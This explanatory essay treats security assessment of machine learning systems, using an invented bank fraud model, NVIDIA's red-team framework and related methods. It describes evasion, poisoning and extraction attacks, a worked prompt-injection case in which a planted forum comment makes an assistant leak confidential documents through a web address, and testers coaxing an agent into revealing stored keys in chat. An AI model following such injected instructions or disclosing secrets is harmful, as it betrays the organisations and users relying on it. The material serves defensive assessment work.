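# Splitting machine learning systems into pipeline, infrastructure and technology layers for security assessment

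## What a machine learning system consists of and what it means to test a part alone

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to data so that it can turn new inputs into predictions or decisions. A machine learning system is the model together with the data, processes, software and machines used to build it, store it, make it available to other programs and act on its output. Security assessors try to find out how an attacker could use such a system to cause harm, and they usually begin by dividing it into parts.

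Developers distinguish the model from the system in much the same way. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) treats the model as the core component and the system as one or more models joined to data inputs, hardware, software and interfaces. The model's share of the system varies a lot. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) contrasts tax software, where a model that predicts audits is a small addition to a large conventional program, with a sales forecaster that consists of a model and a little code to email its predictions each day. The definition of a system should include the code that acts on the model's output because the harm happens there, for example when a program refuses a payment because of a fraud score of 0.97.

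### A fraud-scoring service in three layers

Take a bank that scores card payments for fraud. The bank, its service and all the numbers attached to them are invented.

When a customer pays by card, the payment record enters a transaction database. A feature job, which is a program that turns raw records into numbers a model can use, calculates how many payments the card has made in the past hour and how far the shop is from the previous one. Once a month, a training job fits a new model to old payments that the bank's investigators have labelled as fraudulent or honest, and an evaluation step tests the model on a month of payments not used to train it. The finished model file goes into a model registry, which stores each model with its version number and approval status. An inference server, which is a program that loads a model and answers requests, fetches the approved version and returns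 a score between 0 and 1 for every payment. A blocking rule in the payment software refuses any payment that scores above 0.8.

An assessor can divide this service into three layers, using terms from NVIDIA's red-team framework. The pipeline layer is the sequence of steps from collecting data through training and evaluation to deployment, monitoring and retirement. The infrastructure layer consists of the hosts, clusters, storage and networks that run those steps. The technology layer is the specific software used at each step, such as a training library or a file format.

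| Pipeline step | Infrastructure | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Collect and label payments | Database cluster, investigators' workstations | Database product, labelling tool |
| Compute features | Processing cluster | Data-processing framework |
| Train and evaluate | Machines with graphics processors, shared storage | Training library, experiment tracker |
| Register the model | Registry host and its disks | Registry product, model file format |
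| Serve scores | Server cluster on the internal network | Inference server software |
| Block or allow | Payment host | The bank's own rule code |

These layers are better understood as three views of one system than as three separate parts, and the registry is an example. Assessing it as a pipeline step means checking whether somebody can mark a model as approved when it has not passed evaluation. Assessing it as a host means checking which machines in the bank can reach it and who can log in. Assessing it as a product means using its release number to check whether that release contains a known flaw. The results are independent of one another. For example, a fully patched registry on a closed network may still let a junior analyst promote an untested model to production.

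A component is any part, in any layer, with an interface that allows it to be tested separately. The model is one component among many, and perhaps not the one most likely to fail. RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* places most real-world failures in "glue code", the program logic that connects the parts, but gives no figures.

### Threats and attacks

Before looking for weaknesses, assessors write a threat model, which states what needs protection and from whom, what the attacker knows and can do, and what can go wrong. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* reduces the exercise to four questions: what is the team working on, what can go wrong, what will the team do about it, and did the team do a good enough job?

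How much the attacker knows about the system matters a good deal. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and model architecture, and black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing about it and works through the interfaces ordinary users have. A thief who tries small payments on a stolen card to see which go through is making a black-box attack on the bank. An attack by a dismissed engineer who has a copy of the model file is much closer to white-box.

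A trust boundary is a line in the system where data or commands pass between parties or parts with different privileges. Examples in Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* include the lines between the public internet and a private network and between separate processes on one computer. Microsoft advises that data crossing such a line may need checking before anything relies on it. The shop's own description of a sale crosses a trust boundary when it enters the bank's feature job. Another boundary lies between the data scientists who train models and the production servers that load them.

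A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find and report weaknesses. AI developers also use "red teaming" more loosely to mean any structured search for flaws, including offensive or unwanted outputs that involve no intruder.

Evasion, one of five attacks on models that come up repeatedly, means changing an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. If *f* is the model, *x* an input and *o* the output the attacker wants, the usual research problem is to find a small change δ such that *f*(*x* + δ) = *o*. *Security and Privacy*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook, explains that such changes exist because training only approximates the boundary the designers intended. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020), which examined deployed products at Microsoft, points out that real attackers need not keep δ small. A thief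 trying to get past a bank's fraud model, for example, can split one large purchase into several ordinary-looking ones.

Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker changes the training data or the training process so that the resulting model misbehaves. A gang could push thousands of small, undisputed payments through a shop it owns, and the next month's model would learn to treat that shop as safe. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations, is a crude real case. In 2016, users fed it material that led it to produce antisemitic statements within a day of its release.

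In model extraction, the attacker queries a model many times and uses the answers to recover its details or train a working copy, which helps the attacker plan evasion. Google accused Microsoft of something close to this in 2011. Google had planted fake results for nonsense queries such as "hiybbprqag" in its own search engine, and some weeks later Microsoft's search engine returned the same results.

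Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. An attacker who used it against the bank could learn that a given person is a customer. The textbook chapter reports no known case of a malicious party doing this, so the evidence for the threat currently comes from research demonstrations.

Prompt injection is an attack on a language model in which text in the input makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the application puts untrusted text and the designer's instructions in the same input. The fraud model takes only numbers, so nobody can inject a prompt into it. But if the bank added a language model to summarise letters from customers who dispute a charge, a customer could include an instruction to recommend a refund.

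### Why teams divide the work

The plainest reason to assess a system in parts is that assessing the whole takes too much time and computation. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) note in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* that a colour camera image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power of 1,800,000 different values, and that image is the input to just one component of a vehicle. Nobody can check every state of the whole system. Time also limits threat-modelling meetings. Microsoft recommends at least two hours for a session and, if the system does not fit, splitting it into smaller chunks and modelling each separately.

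Separate tests are also easier to repeat. The bank can run the same held-out payments through each month's model and compare the results, which would be hard to do with live traffic because it changes daily. A component doesn't need to be retested on its own if neither it nor its specification has changed.

People's skills also differ by layer. Someone who can find a misconfigured cluster may not know how to probe a model's decision boundary. Nahar and colleagues, who interviewed 45 practitioners in 28 organisations, describe data science education as centred on statistics and fitting models to given datasets, while software engineers learn to weigh competing qualities and to build and deploy whole systems. Responsibility is often divided the same way. In one of the organisations, a small team used a quality-control product whose model came from four data scientists at another company. They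 delivered it as an interface the team's software could call, so it is clear who should handle a finding about the model. That clarity depends on the interface, though, and Nahar and colleagues note from earlier software research that teams rarely specify interfaces in full.

### When component results add up

A component test assesses one part against its own specification, with the rest of the system absent or simulated. A system test assesses the assembled system against the harm that matters, which for the bank is stolen money. The two tests can produce different results for the same model. Ahmad and colleagues explain that red teamers who get a model before its developers add safeguards can learn about its underlying capabilities, but their results do not represent the safety of the product users will get.

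The interface assumption connects the two kinds of test. It is a condition on a component's inputs and surroundings on which the component's test result depends. Computer scientists who prove programs correct handle such conditions precisely with assume-guarantee reasoning. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses the standard notation ⟨A, M, P⟩, which means that component M satisfies property P while assumption A holds. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) gives the rule for a system made of two components, M₁ and M₂. The system satisfies P if there is an assumption A such that M₁ combined with A satisfies P, and A allows everything M₂ can do.

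With more components, call the assumption of component *i* Aᵢ and its guarantee Gᵢ. A component test supports the statement "if Aᵢ, then Gᵢ" and nothing beyond it. The component results together support a system property P only under two conditions:

1. The other parts and the environment meet every Aᵢ.
2. The guarantees G₁, G₂ and so on, taken together, imply P.

If A₁ depends on G₂ and A₂ depends on G₁, the argument could be circular. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that sound rules for such cases use induction, for example over time.

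The paper's example is an emergency braking system. P requires the car to stop within three seconds when the traffic light is red. The contract for brakes and vehicle requires a stop within three seconds when the image classifier *reports* red. The classifier needs its own contract, but its guarantees are narrow because they cover only regions around known training inputs. The method tries to prove that every point within a region gets the same label. On a collision-avoidance system for drones, it proved 177 regions safe, 125 of them against every wrong label and 52 only against particular ones. The contract guarantees nothing outside the proven regions, so the paper calls for run-time guards to detect inputs that break the assumptions and to trigger a safe fallback.

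The same method applies to the bank, although it has only tests and no proofs. Let P be the claim that the bank blocks at least 90 of every 100 fraudulent payments.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Feature job | A₁: payment records arrive complete | G₁: features are ready within 50 milliseconds, computed as in training |
| Model | A₂: features are computed as in training, and fraud resembles that of the evaluation month | G₂: at least 92 of 100 fraudulent payments score above 0.8 |
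| Inference server | A₃: at most 2,000 requests arrive per second, and the registry supplies the model that passed evaluation | G₃: the model's score comes back unaltered within 100 milliseconds |
| Blocking rule | A₄: a score arrives within 200 milliseconds of the payment | G₄: the rule blocks every payment that scores above 0.8 |

The blocking rule's specification also requires it to allow the payment if no score has arrived after 200 milliseconds, so that a server fault does not stop honest customers from shopping.

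On a normal day the assumptions hold. Records arrive complete, the registry supplies the right file, fraud looks much as it did in the evaluation month, and traffic peaks at 1,200 requests per second. The feature job and the server together take at most 150 milliseconds, which satisfies A₄. So 92 of 100 fraudulent payments score above 0.8, the scores arrive in time for the rule to block those payments, and P holds by a small margin.

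Suppose a gang with stolen card numbers sends a flood of one-cent payments along with its real thefts. Traffic rises to 4,000 requests per second, so A₃ no longer holds. If the server answers late for half of all payments, the rule allows those payments, as specified. If the thefts are spread evenly through the traffic, the bank then blocks only about 46 of every 100 thefts. Nobody has fooled the model, and all four component tests would still pass if engineers repeated them the next morning. The flood, the late scores, the fallback and the theft form an attack path, which is a sequence of steps through several components that ends in the attacker's goal.

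The assumption about traffic is easy to monitor because a counter can raise an alarm at 2,000 requests per second. A₂ is harder to monitor. A learned component is specified by examples and has no full written specification, and the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that its validity rests partly on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment, in particular that the data cover the ways new cases will differ from old ones. Fraudsters deliberately change their methods, so the bank should expect A₂ to fail at some point.

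Writing down the assumptions is difficult. For components that behave as finite-state machines, an algorithm can learn the weakest sufficient assumption, which is the least that the rest of the system must do for P to hold. A bank's fraud service does not come in that form, so its engineers have to list the assumptions by hand. Microsoft gives examples of assumptions that easily go unexamined, such as that open-source dependencies contain no malicious code or that every authenticated user means well.

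### Emergent risk

An emergent risk is a risk of the assembled system that testing each component against its own specification would not reveal. Every statement "if Aᵢ, then Gᵢ" is true, but P can still fail. This can happen because the assembled system breaks an assumption, as in the flood attack, or because the guarantees together do not imply P even though all the assumptions hold. As an example of the second case, suppose the bank also wants to keep outsiders from copying its model, and the payment software sends shops the exact score with each refusal, as its designers intended. Every component meets its specification, but a dishonest shopkeeper can collect enough scores to attempt model extraction.

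Evtimov and colleagues provide the best evidence from deployed products that such faults are common. They had full access to systems with millions of users, and found that vulnerabilities often lay in how program logic combined the outputs of several models and that making each model more accurate would not fix them. In one pattern, a model failed to stop an invalid input, and the models downstream then worked on data outside the range they were valid for. The researchers give no counts, so "often" is their judgement as practitioners.

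A bug that a component test missed is not emergent if a better test against the same specification would have found it. Whether a risk counts as emergent therefore depends on what the specifications contain. If the bank had required its inference server to answer on time at 4,000 requests per second, a load test of the server alone would have exposed the weakness, and the risk would have been a component fault.

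## NVIDIA's red-team framework

The names of the three layers come from a 2023 blog post in which the chip maker NVIDIA introduced its AI red team. The team's offensive security specialists and data scientists assess the company's own machine learning systems. The team wanted a single framework for findings from red teamers, vulnerability scanners and managers. It says the framework lets it address issues "in specific parts of the ML pipeline, infrastructure, or technologies".

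The team never strictly defines those three words, so readers have to infer their meaning from the diagram and the examples. The pipeline is evidently the series of development phases, and the technologies are products such as MLflow and Jupyter. Infrastructure is less clear, because one version of the diagram treats the technology stack, the corporate network and the internet as three infrastructure levels. Putting the bank's hosts and networks in one layer and its software in another is therefore an interpretation of the framework.

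### The parts of the framework

The top level of the framework is governance, risk and compliance, the function that sets a company's security requirements and checks that departments meet them. The red team reports risks to it in three categories. A technical risk is the compromise of a system or process through a technical weakness. A reputational risk is model behaviour that reflects badly on the company, and a compliance risk is a breach of rules that could lead to fines or lost business. NVIDIA notes that a single event can fall into all three categories. If thieves stole customer records from the bank through an unpatched server, the theft would also embarrass the bank and might oblige it to notify the people affected.

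At the bottom is the development lifecycle, which has eight phases. The bank's version would look like this:

| Phase | State of the model | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Before development | The fraud department decides what the model should catch |
| Data collection | Training | Payment records and investigators' labels accumulate |
| Data processing | Training | The feature job turns records into numbers |
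| Model training | Training | The monthly job fits a new model |
| Model evaluation | Training | Engineers test it on a held-out month |
| Model deployment | Inference | The inference server loads the approved file |
| System monitoring | Inference | Engineers watch response times and fraud losses |
| End-of-life | After development | The bank withdraws the old model |

Each phase depends on the one before it, and the team expects a compromise in one phase to affect both earlier and later phases. For example, the feature job prepares data for training and live scoring, so an attacker who altered it could distort both next month's model and today's scores.

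The assessment work has four phases of its own:

| Assessment phase | What assessors look for | Team equipped to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | What an attacker can learn about the system, using techniques from ATT&CK and ATLAS, two public catalogues kept by the US non-profit MITRE | Offensive security |
| Technical vulnerabilities | Ordinary software and configuration flaws | Offensive security |
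| Model vulnerabilities | Extraction, evasion, inversion, membership inference, poisoning | Machine learning researchers |
| Harm and abuse | Malicious uses, bias, models that do not fit the environment they work in | Responsible AI |

Inversion uses a model's answers to reconstruct features of its training data. The team treats prompt injection as a problem that can span the model and technical phases, and doesn't list it among the model vulnerabilities.

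A company can give each phase to a different team, but NVIDIA prefers to keep these skills in one team or in neighbouring ones. It calls the gain in learning and effectiveness "undeniable", though its evidence is anecdotal. Its traditional red teamers now contribute to academic papers, and its data scientists get credit for entries in the public catalogue of software flaws.

### Isolating a part and putting it back

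To use the framework, assessors isolate one part, expand it in detail and then describe it in the context of the whole system. For evasion at the bank, isolating the part means setting aside the hosts and the registry and asking only how an input could make the model return the wrong score. Expanding it means listing techniques that suit this model. Because the model counts recent payments and measures the distance between shops, a thief could wait an hour between purchases and stay close to the cardholder's last shop. Describing it in context means identifying the servers that return the score and the blocking rule that acts on it, then asking how much a thief could steal before an investigator noticed. Assessors need this last step to connect a weakness in the model to the bank's losses, but the framework gives them little help with it.

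One of NVIDIA's examples is a program that passes a language model's output to `exec` or `eval`, Python functions that run text as code. A model specialist would report that the model follows injected instructions, while a software specialist would report that the program runs unchecked text. Together, these faults may let an outsider run code on the company's machine. In October 2025, after assessing dozens of AI applications, NVIDIA still listed this problem among its three most significant findings. It advised developers to map the model's response to a fixed set of permitted functions and to isolate generated code if they must run it.

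### Boundaries between phases and between networks

The framework has two kinds of boundary. One separates phases of the lifecycle, and the other separates levels of infrastructure.

NVIDIA illustrates the boundary between phases with pickle, a Python format for saving objects. A pickle file can contain instructions that run when a program loads it, and model files from the PyTorch library contain pickles. Avoiding the format altogether would be safest, but researchers rely on it. The team therefore suggests allowing pickles in development, blocking them everywhere else and converting production models to a format less prone to code execution, such as ONNX.

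This control enforces an interface assumption, which is that the model file an inference server loads contains numbers and a description of a calculation. Testing the server with harmless files can't show what happens if a file contains an attacker's program. The rule about formats makes the assumption safer, but whoever converts a model has to load the pickle first, so the machine that does this should be on the development side. Conversion also preserves any behaviour an attacker trained into the model, so an ONNX file with no malicious code could still give low scores to a gang's payments.

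Privilege tiers restrict what people and programs at one level can do at another. NVIDIA illustrates them with tools that run without a login. In 2023 it warned that MLflow, which tracks experiments and stores models, had no authentication by default. Starting an MLflow server exposed its host to attack through deserialisation, which turns stored bytes back into program objects. Deserialisation is also what makes pickle dangerous. People often start Jupyter, an interactive coding server, with options that remove authentication, and TensorBoard, which displays training progress, has none.

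The team wants TensorBoard's users to know that it has no login and to set network rules accordingly, but doesn't argue that it should have one. In assume-guarantee terms, TensorBoard's security depends on the assumption that only trusted colleagues can reach it, and the network has to guarantee this. The diagram therefore has boundaries between the technology stack and the corporate network and between that network and the internet. A network engineer who doesn't know about the assumption can remove this protection by opening a port, even if the tool itself hasn't changed. Attackers have exploited exposed tools of this kind, including the computing framework Ray.

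### A tabletop exercise: the open bucket

NVIDIA suggests seven scenarios for tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined incident. In one, an internet-facing server with debugging switched on hosts a model that handles protected health data. In others, a customer asks about personal data used to train several models, a model performs poorly in certain regions, or someone scans the internal network from a server that hosts a language model.

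In another scenario, somebody has gained access to a public storage bucket, a container for files on a cloud service, and changed files. The bucket holds production models. The team provides questions to consider but no worked answer. Suppose the bank's model registry keeps its files in such a bucket.

At the infrastructure layer, the open bucket is a misconfiguration that a scan of storage permissions would find. The framework would class it as a technical vulnerability, and an attacker could discover it through reconnaissance. The bucket connects the internet directly to the technology stack, so the boundaries around the corporate network don't protect the stack. Engineers would close the bucket and check the access logs, if the bank keeps any, to see which files changed and when.

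At the technology layer, the file format matters most. If the bank stores pickle files, every server that loaded an altered file may have run the attacker's code, so the bank has to treat those servers and any passwords on them as compromised. If it stores ONNX files, code execution is less likely, and the main concern is how the altered model behaves.

Deployment comes after evaluation in the pipeline, so the evaluation results describe a file the bank no longer uses. The attacker may have substituted a model that gives low scores to payments at one shop and behaves normally everywhere else. Monitoring would then show normal response times and nearly normal fraud losses. If the bucket also holds training data, next month's model will learn from altered records.

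Model specialists would also notice that anyone who downloaded the model has extracted it without sending any queries, and can use that white-box knowledge to plan evasion even after the bank restores the correct file. The harm could include stolen money and refusals of honest customers. The incident is a technical risk from the start, a reputational risk once customers hear of it, and a compliance risk if the files contain personal data.

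NVIDIA ends by asking whether a technical vulnerability caused the incident, whether it affects any machine learning processes, and who is responsible for the models and would know if somebody changed them. Asking who would know is most useful here, because the bank's data scientists may own the model while its platform engineers own the bucket, and perhaps nobody compares the file in use with the one that passed evaluation. A simple fix would be to record a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file, at evaluation and keep it outside the bucket, so that the inference server could reject any file that doesn't match. This would enforce part of assumption A₃ in the fraud example, that the registry supplies the model that passed evaluation.

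The open bucket is a component fault, because any sensible specification would require it to be private. But its severity depends on the rest of the system. A permissions scan would report the same fault whether the bucket held old press photographs or the model that screens card payments.

### What the framework leaves to its users

The team writes that its methodology "does not prescribe behaviors or processes" but aims to organise them. It is useful for this because it gives assessors a common list of what is in scope and places bias and abuse alongside software flaws, where security engineers who might otherwise ignore them will see them. NVIDIA also taught students a basic method based on the framework at a two-day training course at the Black Hat security conference in 2023.

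NVIDIA says assessors can rate a technical vulnerability in the context of the affected part's function, but it provides no formula for severity and no rule for combining findings, such as a moderate one about storage and a moderate one about deployment. NVIDIA's post also contains no measured results, so it provides no evidence that teams using the framework find more problems than teams without it.

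In the flood attack on the bank, assessors could file the traffic limit under infrastructure, the late answers under technology and the payment fallback under deployment, and note that each part works as specified. The framework has no place to record where one part's design depends on assumptions about another, so someone would have to notice that the server's limit and the payment fallback conflict.

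The team acknowledges that most of its scenarios "span multiple areas" on closer inspection. Giving each assessment phase to a separate team is therefore risky, because connections between findings could be missed. A mixed team may spot these connections in conversation, but separate teams need someone responsible for connecting their findings, and the framework doesn't include that role.

### Attack stages and autonomy levels

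Since 2025 the red team has mostly published on applications built on language models and on agents, which are programs that let a language model choose actions and carry them out with tools. These publications contain little about data collection or training, so an assessor of the bank's fraud model would still need the 2023 phases. The newer publications add a way to describe how an attack unfolds and how untrusted data moves through a system.

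NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* (2025) divides an attack into five stages. In the recon stage, the attacker maps the system. In the poison stage, the attacker puts malicious input where the model will process it, so "poison" covers more than tampering with training. In the hijack stage, the input controls the model's output. In the persist stage, the input stays in memory or storage, where it can affect the model again. In the impact stage, the output triggers an action outside the model, such as a payment. The attacker can also use a hijacked agent to reach more data, or change the agent's goals, which NVIDIA calls iterate/pivot.

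In the worked example, an application looks up documents related to a user's question and adds them to a language model's input. An attacker discovers that the application also collects comments from a developer forum, so they post one containing a hidden instruction. When another user asks about the same topic, the application retrieves the comment along with confidential documents. The model encodes the documents in a web address, and the user's browser sends them to the attacker when it loads that address.

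NVIDIA suggests ways to break the chain at each stage. Developers could process forum comments and internal documents in separate model calls, so that a hijacked call has nothing confidential to leak. They could also remove web addresses from the output. The 2023 framework records where weaknesses are, and the stages add the order in which an attacker exploits them. The example is constructed, and NVIDIA does not measure how often each defence would work.

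How many attack paths there are to check depends largely on who decides the order of the steps. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* (2025) has four levels:

- At level 0, a request leads to a single call to one model.
- At level 1, it leads to several calls in a fixed order.
- At level 2, a model can choose between branches at fixed points.
- At level 3, a model freely decides which tools to use, in what order and when to stop.

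Assessors can list every path through a level 1 or level 2 system. At level 3, the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of steps. For example, an agent that chooses one of five tools at each of ten steps has 5¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 9.8 million.

NVIDIA also provides something close to a rule for combining parts, which is that everything downstream of untrusted data counts as untrusted. In a graph of the workflow's data flows, a sensitive tool is exposed if a path leads to it from an untrusted source. At level 1, designers can often reorder the steps to break that path. At level 3, loops can carry untrusted data to almost any tool, so analyzing the graph in advance would mark nearly everything as exposed and be of little use. NVIDIA recommends cleaning data when the agent retrieves it and, where possible, tracking untrusted data during each run. As a last resort, a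 person can approve every sensitive action.

The risk from a model's autonomy depends largely on what its tools can do, so more autonomy does not automatically mean more risk. An instruction hidden in a letter might mislead a clerk if the bank's letter-reading model can only write summaries, but it could trigger a refund if the model can also issue them.

### Measuring attacks inside an assembled agent

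The 2023 framework came without measurements, but measurements now exist for one agent. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) is by Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues at NVIDIA and the security company Lakera. They treat a system's risk as a combination of its components' risks, which can amplify one another. They accept CVSS, the industry's standard severity score, for ordinary software vulnerabilities, but argue that it is "no longer sufficient" for judging harm to an agent's users, since a weakness in one component can cause harm elsewhere.

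Ghosh and colleagues tested NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which searches documents and the web, summarises what it finds, refines the summary and writes a report, in a fixed order. Normally, a tester who wants to know whether a malicious document can fool the summariser must first get it through the search and ranking steps. If the attack fails, the tester may not know which component stopped it. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this by inserting malicious text directly between the search and the summariser, then measuring its effects at three points in the running system. This let them run a component test while keeping most of the real system in place.

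The study covered 22 scenarios with 21 attacks each and ran every attack five times, for 2,310 runs and 6,930 measurements. Scores ranged from 0 for a failed attack to 1 for complete success. The average score fell from 0.38 at the first summary to 0.17 in the final report for attacks hidden in retrieved text, but rose slightly, from 0.42 to 0.44, for attacks typed by the user. Testing only the first summariser would therefore have more than doubled the estimated risk from retrieved text, while leaving the estimate for hostile users roughly right.

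Ghosh and colleagues also report that the later two steps reduced the risk from retrieved text by 68% and 65%, but these figures don't fit their averages. Reductions of that size would leave a score of about 0.04. The reported score of 0.17 makes sense if the steps left 68% and 65% of the risk in place.

The scores apply only once the search has returned a malicious document, so they don't measure the probability that an attack succeeds from start to finish. The comparison between the two routes is also imperfect because the attacks had different goals. User attacks were often meant to produce unsafe content, while attacks in retrieved text included phishing links and false financial figures. A language model did much of the scoring, and its scores exactly matched human labels in 76.8% of a sample of 99. The assistant's tools could only search and read, so the results may not apply to agents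 that can send money or change files.

The researchers then told the model in the final step not to include unrelated links or text. In the four scenarios they retested, this roughly halved the average score, but at least one attack in each still succeeded completely.

### Controls outside the model

NVIDIA's advice became more prescriptive in 2026, when *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* set three mandatory controls for coding agents. Companies must block agents from accessing arbitrary sites, writing files outside their workspace, and changing configuration files anywhere. The operating system should enforce these limits because an application can inspect a command before it runs but can't monitor the programs that the command starts. This is another form of privilege tiering, with the boundary around the agent.

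NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (2026) describes what the red team found in six months of assessments. The agents it exploited typically had the same weaknesses: poor control over who could use the agent, tools that could run arbitrary code, unrestricted outgoing connections, and passwords or keys in plain text. These are mostly infrastructure and technology problems rather than model problems. The team gives no counts, so readers can't tell how common each weakness was.

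Its account of stolen keys shows how a system can be insecure even when the controls on its individual components work. Network restrictions stopped the testers from sending keys directly to an outside server. The testers then led the agent through a series of apparently legitimate requests until it displayed the keys in the chat. The network restrictions didn't prevent this because the agent could read the keys and reveal them through the chat instead.

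NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* (2026) introduces a different set of layers for agents: the packaged product, the orchestration software that coordinates agents, the harness that gives a model its tools and context, the secure runtime that manages permissions, and the infrastructure that serves the model. The main distinction is between models and harnesses, which can only propose actions, and the runtime and the controls beneath it, which authorise them. NVIDIA considers it an architectural defect if an agent can change anything outside its environment without going through those controls.

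NVIDIA develops OpenShell, a runtime of this kind, so it has an interest in persuading companies to put the boundary there. Its argument still makes sense for other products, since a control offers little protection if an agent can switch it off. The new guidance also includes a recommendation missing from the 2023 framework, that anyone making a security claim should state exactly which paths it covers, what it assumes and what it excludes.

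## Four other ways to divide the same system

Other frameworks divide a machine learning system in different places than NVIDIA's does. The choice of framework can affect which threats assessors find, because they examine the system one piece at a time. If a framework has no piece that covers the bank's blocking rule, an assessor using that framework may never consider what could go wrong with the rule.

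The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research organisation, divides a system into generic components such as datasets and outputs. STRIDE-AI, an academic method, works from the assets that each stage of development produces. Google uses four layers, and OWASP, a software security non-profit, has written test cases for a similar set. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has a seven-layer framework designed for agents.

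### Generic components: the Berryville analysis

An architectural risk analysis looks mainly for weaknesses in a system's design rather than bugs in particular lines of code. In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) applied this approach to a generic system, reasoning that its risks would almost certainly apply to any specific one. They divided the system into nine numbered components: raw data in the world, dataset assembly, datasets, the learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, the model, the inference algorithm and outputs. Arrows between the components represent flows of information. Some later descriptions of the system list ten components.

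An assessor finds threats by mapping a real system onto the nine components and reading the risks listed under each. McGraw and colleagues map Google's neural translation model. Its raw data include Wikipedia articles and news sites, dataset assembly turns the text into pairs of sentences in two languages, and people reach the inference algorithm through Google Translate. The bank's system is about as easy to map. Its payment records are raw data, for instance, and its feature job does the dataset assembly.

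Each risk's label combines its component, a number and a short name. Risk raw:8:looping concerns a model whose outputs come back as its inputs. McGraw and colleagues repeat a rumour that Google Translate once trained on pages it had translated itself. The bank also has a loop. When the rule blocks a payment, investigators may never learn whether it was honest, so this month's scores influence next month's labels. No attacker is involved, but the analysis deliberately includes such design flaws because McGraw and colleagues think a fragile system can't be secure.

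McGraw and colleagues list 78 risks across the nine components and follow each component's list with a set of controls. They also pick out a top ten, which starts with adversarial examples (the altered inputs used in evasion) and data poisoning. Some entries combine several component risks. In online system manipulation, for example, an attacker slowly retrains a model that keeps learning while in use. This entry refers to three risks, listed under the datasets, the learning algorithm and the inference algorithm, so an assessor who worked through the components in order would meet the same attack three times.

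The bank's hosts, model registry and blocking rule have no component of their own. McGraw and colleagues also leave most infrastructure attacks out of their map of known attacks. An assessor could still find an open storage bucket through raw:3:storage, which covers who has access to the data and why, but would have to remember that the bucket also holds models.

### Shostack's criticism and the system-wide list

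Adam Shostack, who wrote a widely cited textbook on threat modelling, reviewed the analysis for *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends blog. He welcomed it as an important step but found its 78 risks hard to use.

One problem is that some risks overlap. Raw data has separate risks called data confidentiality and storage, but Shostack would expect insecure storage to be a confidentiality problem. The text partly distinguishes them, since the confidentiality entry is mostly about sensitive records that training builds into the model, which an attacker can then extract through ordinary use, while the storage entry is about access to the data itself. But an assessor who finds that a contractor can copy the bank's payment database could reasonably file it under either. Shostack also notes that general risks, such as an attacker tampering with inputs, keep recurring, which makes the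 list feel redundant.

The risks are also of different kinds. Shostack's examples are text encoding, which an attacker could exploit; storage, which could go wrong; and legal trouble, which is more a result of something having gone wrong. This makes the total of 78 hard to interpret. If a thief copies the payment database and a regulator fines the bank, the list has separate entries for the cause and the consequence.

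His third point is that the diagram shows information flows as arrows but assigns the risks to the boxes. Shostack thinks that analysing the flows as well would have made him less concerned about overlap and more concerned about redundancy. At the bank, for example, a separate entry for the connection between the payment database and the feature job would make it clear where tampering happens, but the assessor would then have to consider tampering at the database, on the connection and in the job.

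McGraw and colleagues list ten system-wide risks separately because they regard security as "an emergent property of a system". A list organised by component has no natural place for a risk that arises from how the components work together. Shostack calls the system-wide list a second threat analysis and a good complement to the first, and says its entries are more alike. He asked for explicit links between the 78 risks and the shorter lists, then added a correction saying that the top ten already had them, so his request now applies only to the system-wide list. Without those links, someone at the bank who had found a delay in the inference server would have to work out which system-wide risk it contributed to.

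Shostack describes these as challenges that researchers could test with the intended readers, and doesn't consider them fatal. He expects the document to work best for people who already specialise in machine learning security, and sees it more as a finished analysis than as a tool for producing new ones.

In 2024 the institute did a similar analysis of large language models. McGraw counts 81 risks, 23 of them in the "black box" foundation model, the general-purpose model that other companies build on. A bank that rents a closed model can't examine its training data or how the developer trained it, so the bank has to rely on assumptions about its supplier for more than a quarter of the list. McGraw argues that these 23 risks need regulation.

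### Assets and failures: STRIDE-AI

STRIDE is a threat-modelling method that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft. Its name comes from the initials of six types of threat, each of which violates a security property. In *STRIDE-AI*, Mauri and Damiani kept the six types but redefined the properties for machine learning. They presented the method in 2021 and expanded it in 2022.

| Threat | Property it violates | What the property means for a model |
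|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | The output verifiably came from this model |
| Tampering | Integrity | Unauthorised outsiders can't change or add to the information the model uses or produces |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced its output |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Using the model reveals only its input and output |
| Denial of service | Availability | The model gives useful outputs that differ clearly from random noise |
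| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Only authorised parties can submit inputs and receive the outputs |

Confidentiality can be defined more exactly by comparing two models, one trained on the training set *f* and the other on *f* with one entry *e* replaced by a random entry *r*. The training set is confidential if observing the first model reveals no more about *e* than observing the second. The bank, for example, could replace one customer's payment with a random one and retrain. If an outsider can learn more about the original payment from the real model than from the retrained one, the real model leaks information about that payment. A nearest-neighbour model, which classifies a new case by finding the most similar training example, fails this test badly because it contains its training set.

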